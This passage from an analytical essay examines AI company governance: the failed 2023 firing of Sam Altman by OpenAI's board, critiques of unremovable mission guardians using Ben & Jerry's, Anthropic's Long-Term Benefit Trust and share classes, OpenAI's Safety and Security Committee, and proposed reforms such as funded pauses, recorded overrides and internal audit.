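Microsoft's offer made the directors' position much worse. Let $A$ be the value to the mission of OpenAI continuing under Altman, and let $M$ be the value of Altman and most of the staff doing the same work at Microsoft. Count the value of the work stopping altogether as zero. A director who thought that Altman was dangerous enough to make $A$ negative could reasonably prefer to see the company collapse, which is one way to understand Toner's reply to Kwon. But once Microsoft had offered jobs to everyone, a collapse would no longer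 stop the work. If

$$M < A < 0,$$

the director should let Altman come back, because he would do more harm at a company with no non-profit board above him.

According to SarkariForms, Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's safety policy, told the jury that she signed the letter because she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. Sutskever said he changed sides to save OpenAI from destruction, and called his vote to reinstate Altman "a Hail Mary".

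Their testimony also weakens the pessimistic reading, because it shows that not all of the 700 people who signed had confidence in Altman. Murati thought he was sometimes deceptive, but she wanted him to stay because she feared the company would collapse without him. People who sign for that reason might support a board that could show them another way to prevent a collapse.

Popular founders are sometimes forced out. Uber's co-founder Travis Kalanick resigned as chief executive in 2017 under pressure from some of the company's largest investors. OpenAI's investors, by contrast, pushed for the founder's return. A board can probably overrule a founder if investors agree with it, but they are least likely to agree when safety is expensive, which is a serious problem for independent oversight.

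### Poor preparation and silence

A more hopeful explanation is that this particular board handled the firing badly. Sutskever helped organise it, but in the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* from October 2025 he called the process "rushed" and the board inexperienced.

The transcript shows that Sutskever had checked little of what he wrote in his memo. Most or all of the screenshots in it came from Murati. The memo said that Altman had lost an earlier job for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, but he never asked that executive about it. He also didn't ask Kwon about the claim that Altman had misrepresented Kwon's opinion on the safety review of a model called GPT-4 Turbo. Under questioning, Sutskever said he did not know whether the model had gone through the review. He had come to think that second-hand knowledge should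 be "an invitation for further investigation".

Before they voted, the directors could have asked an outside lawyer to investigate, found a successor who was willing to stay, warned Microsoft, and planned what to tell the staff about their shares. Instead, they replaced their first interim chief executive after two days. According to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*, Nadella testified that he could not get a clear answer from them about why they had acted, and he called the affair "amateur city". He also suspected jealousy was involved. Nadella had a large investment to protect, but Murati had also pressed the directors for a fuller explanation.

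Murati's behaviour is probably the best evidence that preparation mattered. She had supplied most of the material against Altman, and the board had put her in charge. If the directors couldn't keep her support, they had little chance of persuading employees who had seen none of the evidence. But her behaviour also fits the pessimistic reading, since it shows that even an executive who distrusted Altman thought the company could not survive without him.

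The directors had reasons for secrecy. Sutskever sent his memo as a disappearing email, and only to the three outside directors, because he thought Altman would "find a way to make them disappear" if he learned of their discussions. Any lawyer, candidate or investor they consulted could have warned him. Their majority was also fragile because it depended on Sutskever, who had at one point supported removing Toner from the board and later changed his mind about Altman within days.

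The need for secrecy before the vote does not explain why the directors stayed silent afterwards, because they had much less to lose by giving examples once Altman knew. They may have wanted to protect the executives who had talked to them, or feared a lawsuit, but their silence left employees to choose between a leader they knew and a one-sentence accusation. A good explanation might not have won over people who were about to sell their shares, but the board would have risked little by offering one.

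### What the board could not find out

Another reading is that the directors were right to act and that their troubles show why overseers need their own access to information. Toner and McCauley later argued in the Economist that the failure of OpenAI's board is a reason to strengthen outside oversight, not to give up on it.

Their testimony supports at least part of this. A board that learns from social media about its company's most important product cannot judge beforehand whether the product is safe. The directors had full legal control of the company, but no staff of their own to report on what was happening inside it. They learned about the alleged problem with the safety review because two executives, Sutskever and Murati, chose to confide in them, and they might never have heard about it otherwise.

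An independent risk officer or internal auditor could have found out whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review. The answer might have strengthened the case against Altman, or shown that the complaint was a misunderstanding. Musk's lawyers later asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Musk's side, to assume that Altman had skipped a safety review and misled people about it. Schizer told the jury that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

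It is harder to say whether the directors were right to fire Altman. They could have demanded direct reports from the safety staff, or an outside investigation, and left dismissal as a later option. They may have thought that someone who had resisted oversight for years would evade those measures too. On the public evidence, they had good grounds to act, but weaker grounds for taking the most drastic action available before anyone had checked the claims.

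Access to information helps an overseer notice a danger, and it can also help persuade others to accept the overseer's decision. The directors needed to convince 770 employees and a large investor, but their evidence was hearsay and screenshots that they were unwilling to show. An auditor's finding would have been easier to publish and harder to dismiss as jealousy. It still might not have been enough, because many of the people the directors had to convince would have lost money by agreeing.

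The board's independence would also have needed more attention, because an overseer in this industry needs to be independent of the company's competitors as well as of the company. OpenAI's lawyer used the deposition to draw out Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker linked to Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president. This doesn't show that Toner acted for Anthropic, but when a board fires a chief executive and then discusses a merger with a rival company, employees will naturally question its members' loyalties.

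Altman himself made a good case for oversight at the trial. He said he and his co-founders had started OpenAI partly because they didn't think any one person should control powerful AI, "no matter how good their intents are". He recalled that when they asked Musk what would happen to his control of the company after he died, Musk suggested it might pass to his children.

### Ben & Jerry's and the danger of doing too much

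Critics usually complain that boards like OpenAI's will give in to the pressure for profit and do too little. Fried and Reiter agree that this can happen, but think such boards may also do too much.

Fried and Reiter use the term "self-appointed mission guardians" for people who choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a mission. A company can reward a manager for raising profits, but it can't easily measure a benefit to humanity and reward guardians for it. If investors can't dismiss the guardians either, little stops them from taking a costly stand that fails. Fried and Reiter fear "double trouble", in which guardians harm the investors and also set back their own mission. They argue that this happened at OpenAI and, two years earlier, at the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

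Unilever, a large consumer goods company, bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000. To get the deal, it agreed to an 11-member board whose nine independent directors chose their own successors. The board would protect the brand and its social mission, while Unilever would appoint the chief executive and control finances and operations. The two sides kept their disputes private for about 20 years.

In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract, because it did not want its ice cream sold in the Israeli-occupied territories. Its independent directors had made the decision over Unilever's objections. At least six US states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities, and the licensee sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled by giving the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names.

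Unilever put its ice cream brands into a separate company in 2025. The new owner imposed term limits that removed the chair and two other independent directors, and the rest resigned rather than sign its code of conduct. The former directors are challenging the changes in court.

Fried and Reiter conclude that investors should be wary of guardians they can't remove. They see more promise in Anthropic's arrangement, because a large enough majority of shareholders can end the Long-Term Benefit Trust. They acknowledge that this also weakens the guardians' power to protect society, and they do not claim to know whether OpenAI's arrangement is good for the public overall.

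### How much two cases can show

Fried and Reiter know of only three firms with guardians of this kind, and Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI are the only two whose investors could not remove the guardians, so they did not pick these two failures from a long list of similar companies. Still, two failures out of two are limited evidence that such breakdowns are common. If each company had an independent chance $p$ of breaking down this way, the chance that both would is $p^2$. Even if $p$ were only 30%, both would fail 9% of the time. Ben & Jerry's also went about 21 years before its open breakdown and OpenAI about four, roughly 25 years in total.

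The Ben & Jerry's board had successes in some of those years. It says that in 2008 it objected to closing a Vermont factory, and that Unilever kept the factory open. Successes like this attract much less attention than a boycott, so counting public disasters makes guardians look worse than they are.

Fried and Reiter's definition excludes companies such as Novo Nordisk, the Danish drugmaker, because the mission of its controlling foundation fits well with investors' interests. It also excludes the clothing company Patagonia, which has no outside investors. These exclusions make sense in a study of conflict between guardians and investors, but they remove most of the evidence on how mission-driven control works in general and leave an ice cream company as the only comparison for OpenAI.

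The harm at Ben & Jerry's is also less clear than the term "double trouble" suggests. Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value over a short period around the announcement, but it published disappointing results at the same time. Its chief executive's departure followed the boycott, a failed attempt to buy a healthcare business and the arrival of an activist investor. The directors lost on their main aim, but in a later settlement they won a promise, amended in 2023, of $2 million a year for Palestinian almond farmers for at least ten years. They have since accused Unilever of breaking that promise. Fried discloses that he has served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

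In both cases the guardians failed because somebody else controlled what they needed. The Ben & Jerry's directors could refuse to renew a licence, but Unilever could still give the licensee permanent rights. OpenAI's directors could fire Altman but couldn't make the staff stay. Investors could therefore defeat these guardians without being able to remove them. Fried and Reiter treat this as guardians doing too much, but it could equally be that the guardians had too little practical power to finish what they started.

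The two diagnoses lead to different remedies. If guardians do too much, shareholders should be able to dismiss them. If they have too little practical power, they need better information, money to survive a dispute and a successor ready to take over. Fried and Reiter doubt that directors accountable to people with money at stake would have let either breakdown happen. They are probably right, but such directors might also have ignored a chief executive's lack of candour while the company was doing well.

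Still, two cases are enough to show that guardians can make things worse by their own standards. An independent overseer who starts a conflict and loses may have less influence afterward than one who waited.

### Whether OpenAI became less safe

Fried and Reiter write that OpenAI "may well have been rendered less safe" by the failed firing. Fried was less cautious in an interview. Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, quotes him as saying that overall safety seemed to have suffered, because all the directors who cared about it had left, as had leading researchers.

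There is some evidence for this. Campbell told the jury that she worried about the new directors because they had less experience with safety than the old ones. OpenAI closed its Superalignment team in 2024 and, later that year, the AGI Readiness team, where she worked. About half of her teammates left the company rather than take another job there. Sutskever and Murati also left and started rival companies.

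But the departures are not proof that OpenAI's models became more dangerous, and nobody has compared the company's safety record before and after the crisis in a way that would isolate its effect. Some people might have left even if the board had never acted. Sutskever may well have, since he had wanted Altman gone for at least a year. Murati stayed for most of another year after the crisis. Many of those who left kept working on safety elsewhere, so their leaving could have made OpenAI less safe without making AI as a whole less safe.

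Fried's description of the board is also too sweeping, because D'Angelo voted to fire Altman and was still a director in late 2025. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can now halt a release, though it is unclear how much of that power came from the crisis and how much from the state officials who later reviewed the company's restructuring.

If the directors had done nothing, Altman would have stayed in charge, with a board that didn't trust him and often didn't know what he was doing. The failed firing should be compared with that outcome. It may have made OpenAI less safe by driving out people who might have restrained him, but it may also have made it a little safer by drawing regulators' and the public's attention to how the company was run. The evidence shows that the directors lost most of their influence over safety at OpenAI, but it doesn't show that the company's models became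 more dangerous as a result.

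## Combining founder control with outside checks

OpenAI's board was able to fire Sam Altman because he and his co-founders had agreed to answer to it. People who want to combine founder control with outside checks think this arrangement was a good idea that OpenAI carried out badly. They believe a founder's commitment to safety does the most good when it leads the founder, before any disagreement arises, to give someone else the power to say no.

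Founders are well placed to write outside checks into a company's charter while it is young and investors are competing to back it. A later chief executive would struggle to get shareholders to approve the same terms. A founder who cares about safety has reasons to want these checks, since successors may care less and the founder's own judgement may slip as the stakes grow.

The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that Anthropic wanted a legal structure that could commit it to safety and still let it earn profits for investors. In Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), Daniela Amodei wrote that the company had made significant progress on its mission, "but I wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith".

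An arrangement binds a founder only if it still works when the founder wants to get out of it. To test an arrangement, we need to ask who could use it against the founder, how much those people would know about the models, and who could take that power away from them.

### How much a second veto adds

An illustration with invented numbers shows what a second veto could achieve. Suppose a founder has an 80% chance of noticing a dangerous release, a 50% chance of being willing to stop it, and a 95% chance of making the stop hold. An independent body with real power notices only 60% of dangers, but it is willing to act 80% of the time and its stops hold 80% of the time. The chances of stopping a dangerous release are then

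$$0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.95 = 0.38 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.6 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.384.$$

The founder or the outside body alone stops about 38% of dangerous releases. If their failures are unrelated, together they stop $1 - (0.62 \times 0.616)$, or about 62%. If the body fails whenever the founder does, together they stop no more than 38%, so the second veto adds almost nothing.

The truth is probably somewhere in between, and it depends on which condition the founder fails. If the body relies on the founder's staff and notices only dangers that the founder has also noticed, the two still stop about 58% of dangerous releases, because this founder's main weakness is unwillingness to act, and the body can act when the founder is unwilling. If the founder's first two numbers are swapped, giving a 50% chance of noticing and an 80% chance of being willing, the founder alone still stops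 38%, but adding the same body raises the total to just 46%. The experiments on motivated reasoning suggest that founders are more likely to fail at noticing, so an overseer probably needs its own source of evidence.

A second veto also blocks more safe models. If each veto-holder wrongly halts 5% of safe releases, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they halt $1 - 0.95^2$, or 9.75%. Out of 100 releases, two of them dangerous, the second veto would on average stop about half of one extra dangerous release and about five extra safe ones, or roughly ten safe releases for every dangerous one. That would be a bad trade if the danger were an embarrassing chatbot, but a very good one if the danger were a catastrophe and most false alarms led to a few weeks of further testing.

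A weak risk officer stops far fewer dangerous releases than the independent body. If the officer notices dangers and is willing to act as often as that body, but the officer's stops hold only 30% of the time, the officer alone stops $0.6 \times 0.8 \times 0.3$, or about 14%, of dangerous releases. The founder and the officer together stop about 47%, still more than the founder alone. But if the founder became careless because somebody else was checking, and the founder's chance of noticing fell from 80% to below about 58%, the company would be less safe with the officer than without one. The empowered body doesn't carry this risk on these numbers, since it would stop 38% of dangerous releases even if the founder stopped none.

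### Who chooses Anthropic's directors

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 with five classes of stock, which separate financial stake from voting power. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) and *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describe the classes.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
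|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other ordinary shareholders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes most of the directors | No |
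| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The board has seven seats. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the general vote fills three and the trust fills the other four. The founders' single share therefore decides who gets the three seats, and public investors can't elect anybody if the founders agree among themselves. But the founders can't elect a majority of the board. Since a board can ordinarily dismiss a chief executive, the trust could in principle choose directors who would remove Dario Amodei.

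The seven founders own their share jointly. According to Lichtenberg, if most of them can't agree on how to vote it, its votes are split the same way as the public's Class A votes. So, unlike Mark Zuckerberg with his votes at Meta, no founder can use the share alone, and a chief executive who lost the confidence of the other founders could lose his seat on the board. However, the seven have worked together for years and will often have the same blind spots.

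The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in their jointly owned company for 90 days. Public shareholders would then control the vote for the seats that the trust doesn't fill. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article, reports that the board would also divide into three groups serving three-year terms, so investors could replace only some of the directors each year. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust should outlast the founders it is meant to check. Anthropic has thus planned for its founders' departure better than most companies.

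The trust has not always had a majority in practice. In early October, one of its four seats had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest, so for more than four months Dario Amodei would have had the deciding vote if the two groups had disagreed. The trustees could have changed this at any time by filling the seat. They may have been looking for the right person, but the vacancy shows that a check that depends on one vote is fragile.

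### When the trust and the founders disagree

Zinner and Sharma say that one of the trust's four seats needs additional approval. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Employees could therefore decide a dispute over a director the trust wants, by voting the Class E shares that Anthropic created for them.

Employees know much more about the company than outside investors do, and many joined Anthropic because of its mission. Class E shares pay nothing, so they don't by themselves give staff a reason to vote for profit, but most employees presumably own or expect to own ordinary shares too. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that employees lose their voting stock if they go to work for a rival, so those who do so because they have lost faith in the founders can't vote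 against them.

OpenAI's staff supported Altman in 2023, some because they feared the company would collapse. A formal vote might go better for the overseers. Employees could take a side without threatening to resign, and the trustees could present their evidence to the staff, which OpenAI's directors never did. Even so, founders who had hired most of the voters and led them for years would start with a large advantage. The trust's power over directors is probably strongest when the founders' case is too weak to persuade even the staff.

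### Who the trustees are and what they can do

Anthropic wanted the trust to make directors balance profit and public benefit properly at "key junctures" (*The Long-Term Benefit Trust*), when the company's decisions could affect people far beyond it. According to Anthropic (2026), the trustees hold no equity in the company and are independent of its management and investors. They therefore come much closer to independence of position than the founders do.

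Trustees choose one another by majority vote and serve one-year terms, renewable without limit. Before they appoint somebody, they must notify the board's nominating and governance committee. Daniela Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders, sits on that committee, so the notice gives a founder an early chance to object, though not a veto. Nasdaq normally expects such committees to be independent, but it exempts companies that a single holder controls. Anthropic qualifies because its independent trust elects most of the board, and it has used the exemption to put Amodei on the committee.

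Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people for such important decisions was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Founders helped select the first trustees, which might have helped preserve the mission or made the trustees less independent. Trustees now pick their own successors, so the founders' influence over the selection should fade, though people who choose their own colleagues often choose people like themselves.

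The trust had four members and a vacancy when Anthropic filed to go public. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine leads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke chaired the US Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. All are accomplished, and Bernanke has seen firsthand how a system full of skilled risk managers can fail, but none is known mainly for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The board's safety and risk committee has a similar gap. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drugmaker Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, though Narasimhan has experience in an industry that must prove its products safe before selling them.

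The trust also has no direct power to stop an ordinary release. Popular AI reports that Anthropic's filing denies the trustees any authority over day-to-day management or strategy. The company must warn them before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, and it needs their approval for a Risk Report that relies heavily on competitors' actions. In other cases, the trustees would have to persuade the directors to intervene, or replace directors until the board was willing to overrule the chief executive. That might take weeks, whereas a release can take a day. To influence a particular launch, the trustees would need to learn about the problem early and already have sympathetic directors in place.

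### Ending, changing and enforcing the trust

The trust protects the public only if nobody can easily abolish it. In its early form, it had what Anthropic called a failsafe, which let a large enough majority of shareholders change it without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation*, a post from June 2024, reported that the company's incorporation documents contained the voting thresholds for such changes. Its author had worried that the trust might be powerless and found the documents only slightly reassuring. In May 2026, Fried and Reiter still said that shareholders could end the trust.

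Anthropic then rewrote its charter before the listing. In early October, loops found nothing in it that let other shareholders override the trust. The charter allowed the trust's special stock to be converted into ordinary stock, but only with the consent of the trust and large majorities of several classes of shareholder. Loops presumed that any power to dissolve the trust was in the trust agreement, which was still secret. On October 22, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, complained that a trust able to fill the board and block important decisions was operating under undisclosed terms. Anthropic filed the agreement four days later as an exhibit to its registration statement.

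Publishing the agreement was a real improvement, but the commentary on it doesn't settle whether the shareholder power described in May survived the listing. Stokel-Walker says that changing the structure requires substantial agreement from several parties, which could mean that the trustees must consent or only that several groups of shareholders must. The answer depends on the amendment and termination clauses of the trust agreement and the new charter.

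If the power did survive, the founders' new share could change who benefits from it. Suppose, for illustration, that ending the trust took 75% of all votes and that the founders' share counted. The founders would start with 50.1% and need about half of the remaining votes, while investors could never reach 75% without them. A failsafe that once protected investors from a reckless trust would then mainly serve the founders, who should not have the power to dismiss an overseer meant to bind them. Rules that excluded the founders' share from the count, or required the trustees' consent, would avoid this.

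Someone must also be able to make the trustees do their job. Sharma reports that under the filed agreement, outside investors, alone or as a group, can enforce its terms only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant voting power for a continuous year and keep it throughout the lawsuit. The founders' special share and any shares that trustees own don't count towards the total. The trustees, the company and the holder of the founders' share have separate rights to enforce the agreement.

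Few investors could meet this test. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, by Zinner's account, but their shares are Class N, which has no general vote and so presumably doesn't count. Even if only half of Anthropic's $1.5 trillion value were in voting shares, a 10% stake would cost about $75 billion. People who first bought shares in the November offering can't qualify until late 2027 at the earliest. The high threshold protects trustees from lawsuits by investors who dislike an expensive safety decision. But if the trustees grew lax and the founders were happy about it, the founders would have little reason to sue, even though they have the easiest route to court. People whom a dangerous model might harm aren't on the list of those who can sue.

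### What outside reviewers add

An outside reviewer with good access could supply some of the technical knowledge the trustees lack. METR's November 2026 reviews of Anthropic are the best evidence so far of how such a review might work. METR found an understatement in the public Risk Report. Neither the founders' commitment nor the staff who could read the private version had prevented it.

The review may also have influenced Anthropic, which announced five days later that it had met its threshold for automated research. The company had already warned that it might meet the threshold soon, but it would have been awkward to keep denying that it had after an informed outsider had just called it plausible.

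METR's review came out on November 5, but it assessed the models in use on July 15, sixteen weeks earlier. If it had found an unacceptable danger, people would already have been exposed to it for most of that time. A review after the fact can improve the next decision and discourage a company from distorting the truth, but it can't stop the release it examines. METR has no power to halt anything, so in the terms of the illustration, it raises the chance that somebody notices a danger, but others would have to stop it.

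Anthropic's cuts to METR's broader assessment of the company's research speed show a different limit, because readers have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence they can't see. This is better than trusting Anthropic alone, since METR doesn't profit from Anthropic's models. It would be better still if someone other than Anthropic made the final decision on disputed cuts. The trust could do this, perhaps with advice from a security specialist, because the trustees gain nothing by hiding embarrassing figures and wouldn't want to publish details that would speed up AI research.

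The company also decides which outside evaluators get access. Amodei has promised them permanent access, and in Mowshowitz's reading of the share filing, this is the only part of his plan for slowing frontier AI development that Anthropic will carry out without waiting for the whole industry. Permanent access would help evaluators discover dangers sooner. But evaluators who depend on the company's goodwill may hesitate to publish findings that could lose them that access.

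The trust's new power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports is probably the most promising part of Anthropic's arrangements, because it connects people who can understand the evidence with people who can replace directors. For a review to affect a release, though, the trust would have to commission it before the release and get the unredacted result directly from the reviewers.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

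The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has the direct power that Anthropic's trust lacks. In October 2025, as part of its restructuring, OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general that explicitly authorizes the committee to require changes to safety procedures, including halting a release. Stokel-Walker notes that the committee can do this even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

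That last provision matters because a committee that could act only when a model broke the rules would depend on the rules being right, and companies write and revise those rules themselves. The SSC can stop a model because it finds the evidence unconvincing. It can also object to one release without trying to remove Altman, so it needn't start the kind of fight that the 2023 board lost. The committee's authority is part of an agreement with a state official, so OpenAI would presumably have a harder time withdrawing it than Anthropic had dropping its promise to pause.

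The committee's independence is less clear. Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company it controls, so they help run the business they oversee on the public's behalf. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar at UCLA, told Stokel-Walker that for people in that position "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". But she thought the settlement was stronger than earlier proposals that would have left the non-profit mainly giving out grants.

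Even directors with no shares have a reason to want the business to do well. The OpenAI Foundation owns about 26% of OpenAI, so if halting a release reduced the company's value by $40 billion, the Foundation would lose more than $10 billion that it could have spent on good causes. Anthropic's founders have the same incentive with the equity they have pledged to charity, but the trustees who oversee them hold no equity.

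OpenAI has partly dealt with the overlap. Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor who chairs the SSC, sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board as a non-voting observer, so he can hear what management tells the company's directors without sharing responsibility for its commercial results. Christiano, a former trustee of Anthropic's trust, has the specialist knowledge of AI safety that the trust's current members seem to lack. With both men on its board, the Foundation is less likely to learn about an important release from social media, as Helen Toner did with ChatGPT. But two specialists can't repeat a company's tests alone, and if the committee gets all its evidence from the staff who advise Altman, it will tend to miss what they miss.

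Stokel-Walker points out that having the right to intervene is different from using it. Outsiders would learn more from a real case in which the committee had halted a model over Altman's objection than from the wording of the memorandum, but they would learn little from the absence of such a case. Suppose the empowered body from the illustration reviews ten releases, each with a 2% chance of being dangerous. It would halt a given release about 5.7% of the time, counting both correct stops and false alarms. About 56% of the time, it would therefore let all ten through, just as a committee that never intended to stop anything would.

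Outsiders could tell these two committees apart more easily if they could see smaller interventions. A working committee would sometimes ask for another test, a narrower release or a stronger safeguard, long before it needed to halt anything. Aprill says it is hard to judge how well a company is governed because it has to disclose little. OpenAI could publish how many releases the committee reviewed each year, how often it demanded changes and whether management made them, without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

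### Protection from removal

An overseer whom the chief executive can dismiss will struggle to enforce a decision to stop a release. In the illustration, when the chance that an officer's decision stands rises from 30% to 80%, the share of dangerous releases that the officer and founder together stop rises from 47% to 62%. The studies of bank risk officers also suggest that overseers need this kind of authority.

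Anthropic could let only the directors chosen by the trust remove the Responsible Scaling Officer, and require them to give the trustees their reasons. This reform would do more good if the officer, or a second officer, came from outside the founding group. Sam McCandlish, who held the post in November 2026, is one of the seven people behind the founders' special share. That probably makes him harder to push out than a hired officer, but it doesn't make him independent, and protecting a founder from removal would mostly strengthen the founders.

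Complete protection from dismissal would be a mistake, because an overseer can also be incompetent or stubborn, and Fried and Reiter's warning about guardians whom nobody can remove applies here. A fixed term of several years, with dismissal only for serious failings, would be a sensible compromise. The overseer's pay should also be fixed in advance and exclude stock, because job security would do little to protect the overseer's independence if half of their savings depended on the next launch.

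### A funded pause

In Sharma's 90-day exercise, the finance chief would work out which computing bills continue during a delay, what the company still owes its customers, and how the delay would affect cash, financial forecasts and staff pay. The 90-day period is meant as a stress test, not a standard length for delays. If the exercise shows that a pause would cause a financial crisis, the power to pause is of little practical use.

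The share sale strengthened Anthropic's already comfortable financial position. Zinner reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a private sale alongside it, and that about $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments fell due in the twelve months after September 30, or less than $18 billion a quarter. At that rate, the new money alone would cover the commitments for more than a year and a half without any revenue, and Anthropic would still have revenue if customers could use the existing models.

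But Anthropic intends to use the money for general purposes, including computing, rather than set it aside. The more it commits to future data centres, the less it will have available for a delay. A safety pause that made Anthropic miss a revenue target could also reduce both its sales and its funding from Google. Rijo reports that Google can tie some of its financing to such targets, which Anthropic has redacted from the published contracts. After the listing, $10 billion of Google's financing remained available, subject to conditions. Anthropic could try to negotiate a clause requiring Google to disregard safety pauses when it applies the targets, and a supplier that values safety should be willing to discuss one.

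Setting aside money for a pause makes people more willing to pause, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will notice a danger. No plausible reserve would cover Anthropic's computing commitments through a halt lasting years.

### Recorded overrides

Companies could start recording overrides almost immediately. Sharma proposes that anyone who overrides a pause be named and write down their reasons before the release, so that the chief executive can't go ahead first and explain later. The research on accountability suggests that this timing matters. If somebody bypasses the procedure, Sharma wants the matter to go promptly to a board committee, with a plan to correct it and clear consequences for the person responsible.

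The record would also let a board look back after a few years at the cases where the overseer objected and the founder went ahead, and see who had been right more often. That evidence is now missing, and it would be a much better basis for deciding how much to trust the founder than speeches about the mission.

A determined founder could defeat the system by discouraging formal objections. An officer who says "I have concerns" in a corridor leaves no written objection to override. Lawyers might also advise people to write as little as possible, in case a court later reads what they wrote. The company should therefore record the overseer's opinion on every major release, even undisputed ones, and send it straight to the trust or the SSC. Nobody would then have to decide whether a disagreement was serious enough to write down.

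### Internal audit

Internal auditors would be useful mainly for checking that all of this happens. They could find out whether a model went through its required review, whether anyone changed a threshold after seeing a result, and whether the board received the same figures as the chief executive.

As a newly listed company, Anthropic will have to assess its controls over financial reporting anyway. Extending similar checks to safety decisions would cost little compared with its computing bills. The auditors should report to directors who don't work for the company. At OpenAI, they should also report to Foundation directors who don't sit on the company's board.

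Audit has a narrower purpose than the other reforms. An auditor can confirm that staff ran the tests, kept the results and followed the procedure, but a company can do all this and still release a dangerous model because the tests were poor. Identifying poor tests requires people who understand the models well enough to design better ones, and enough time to run them before the release.
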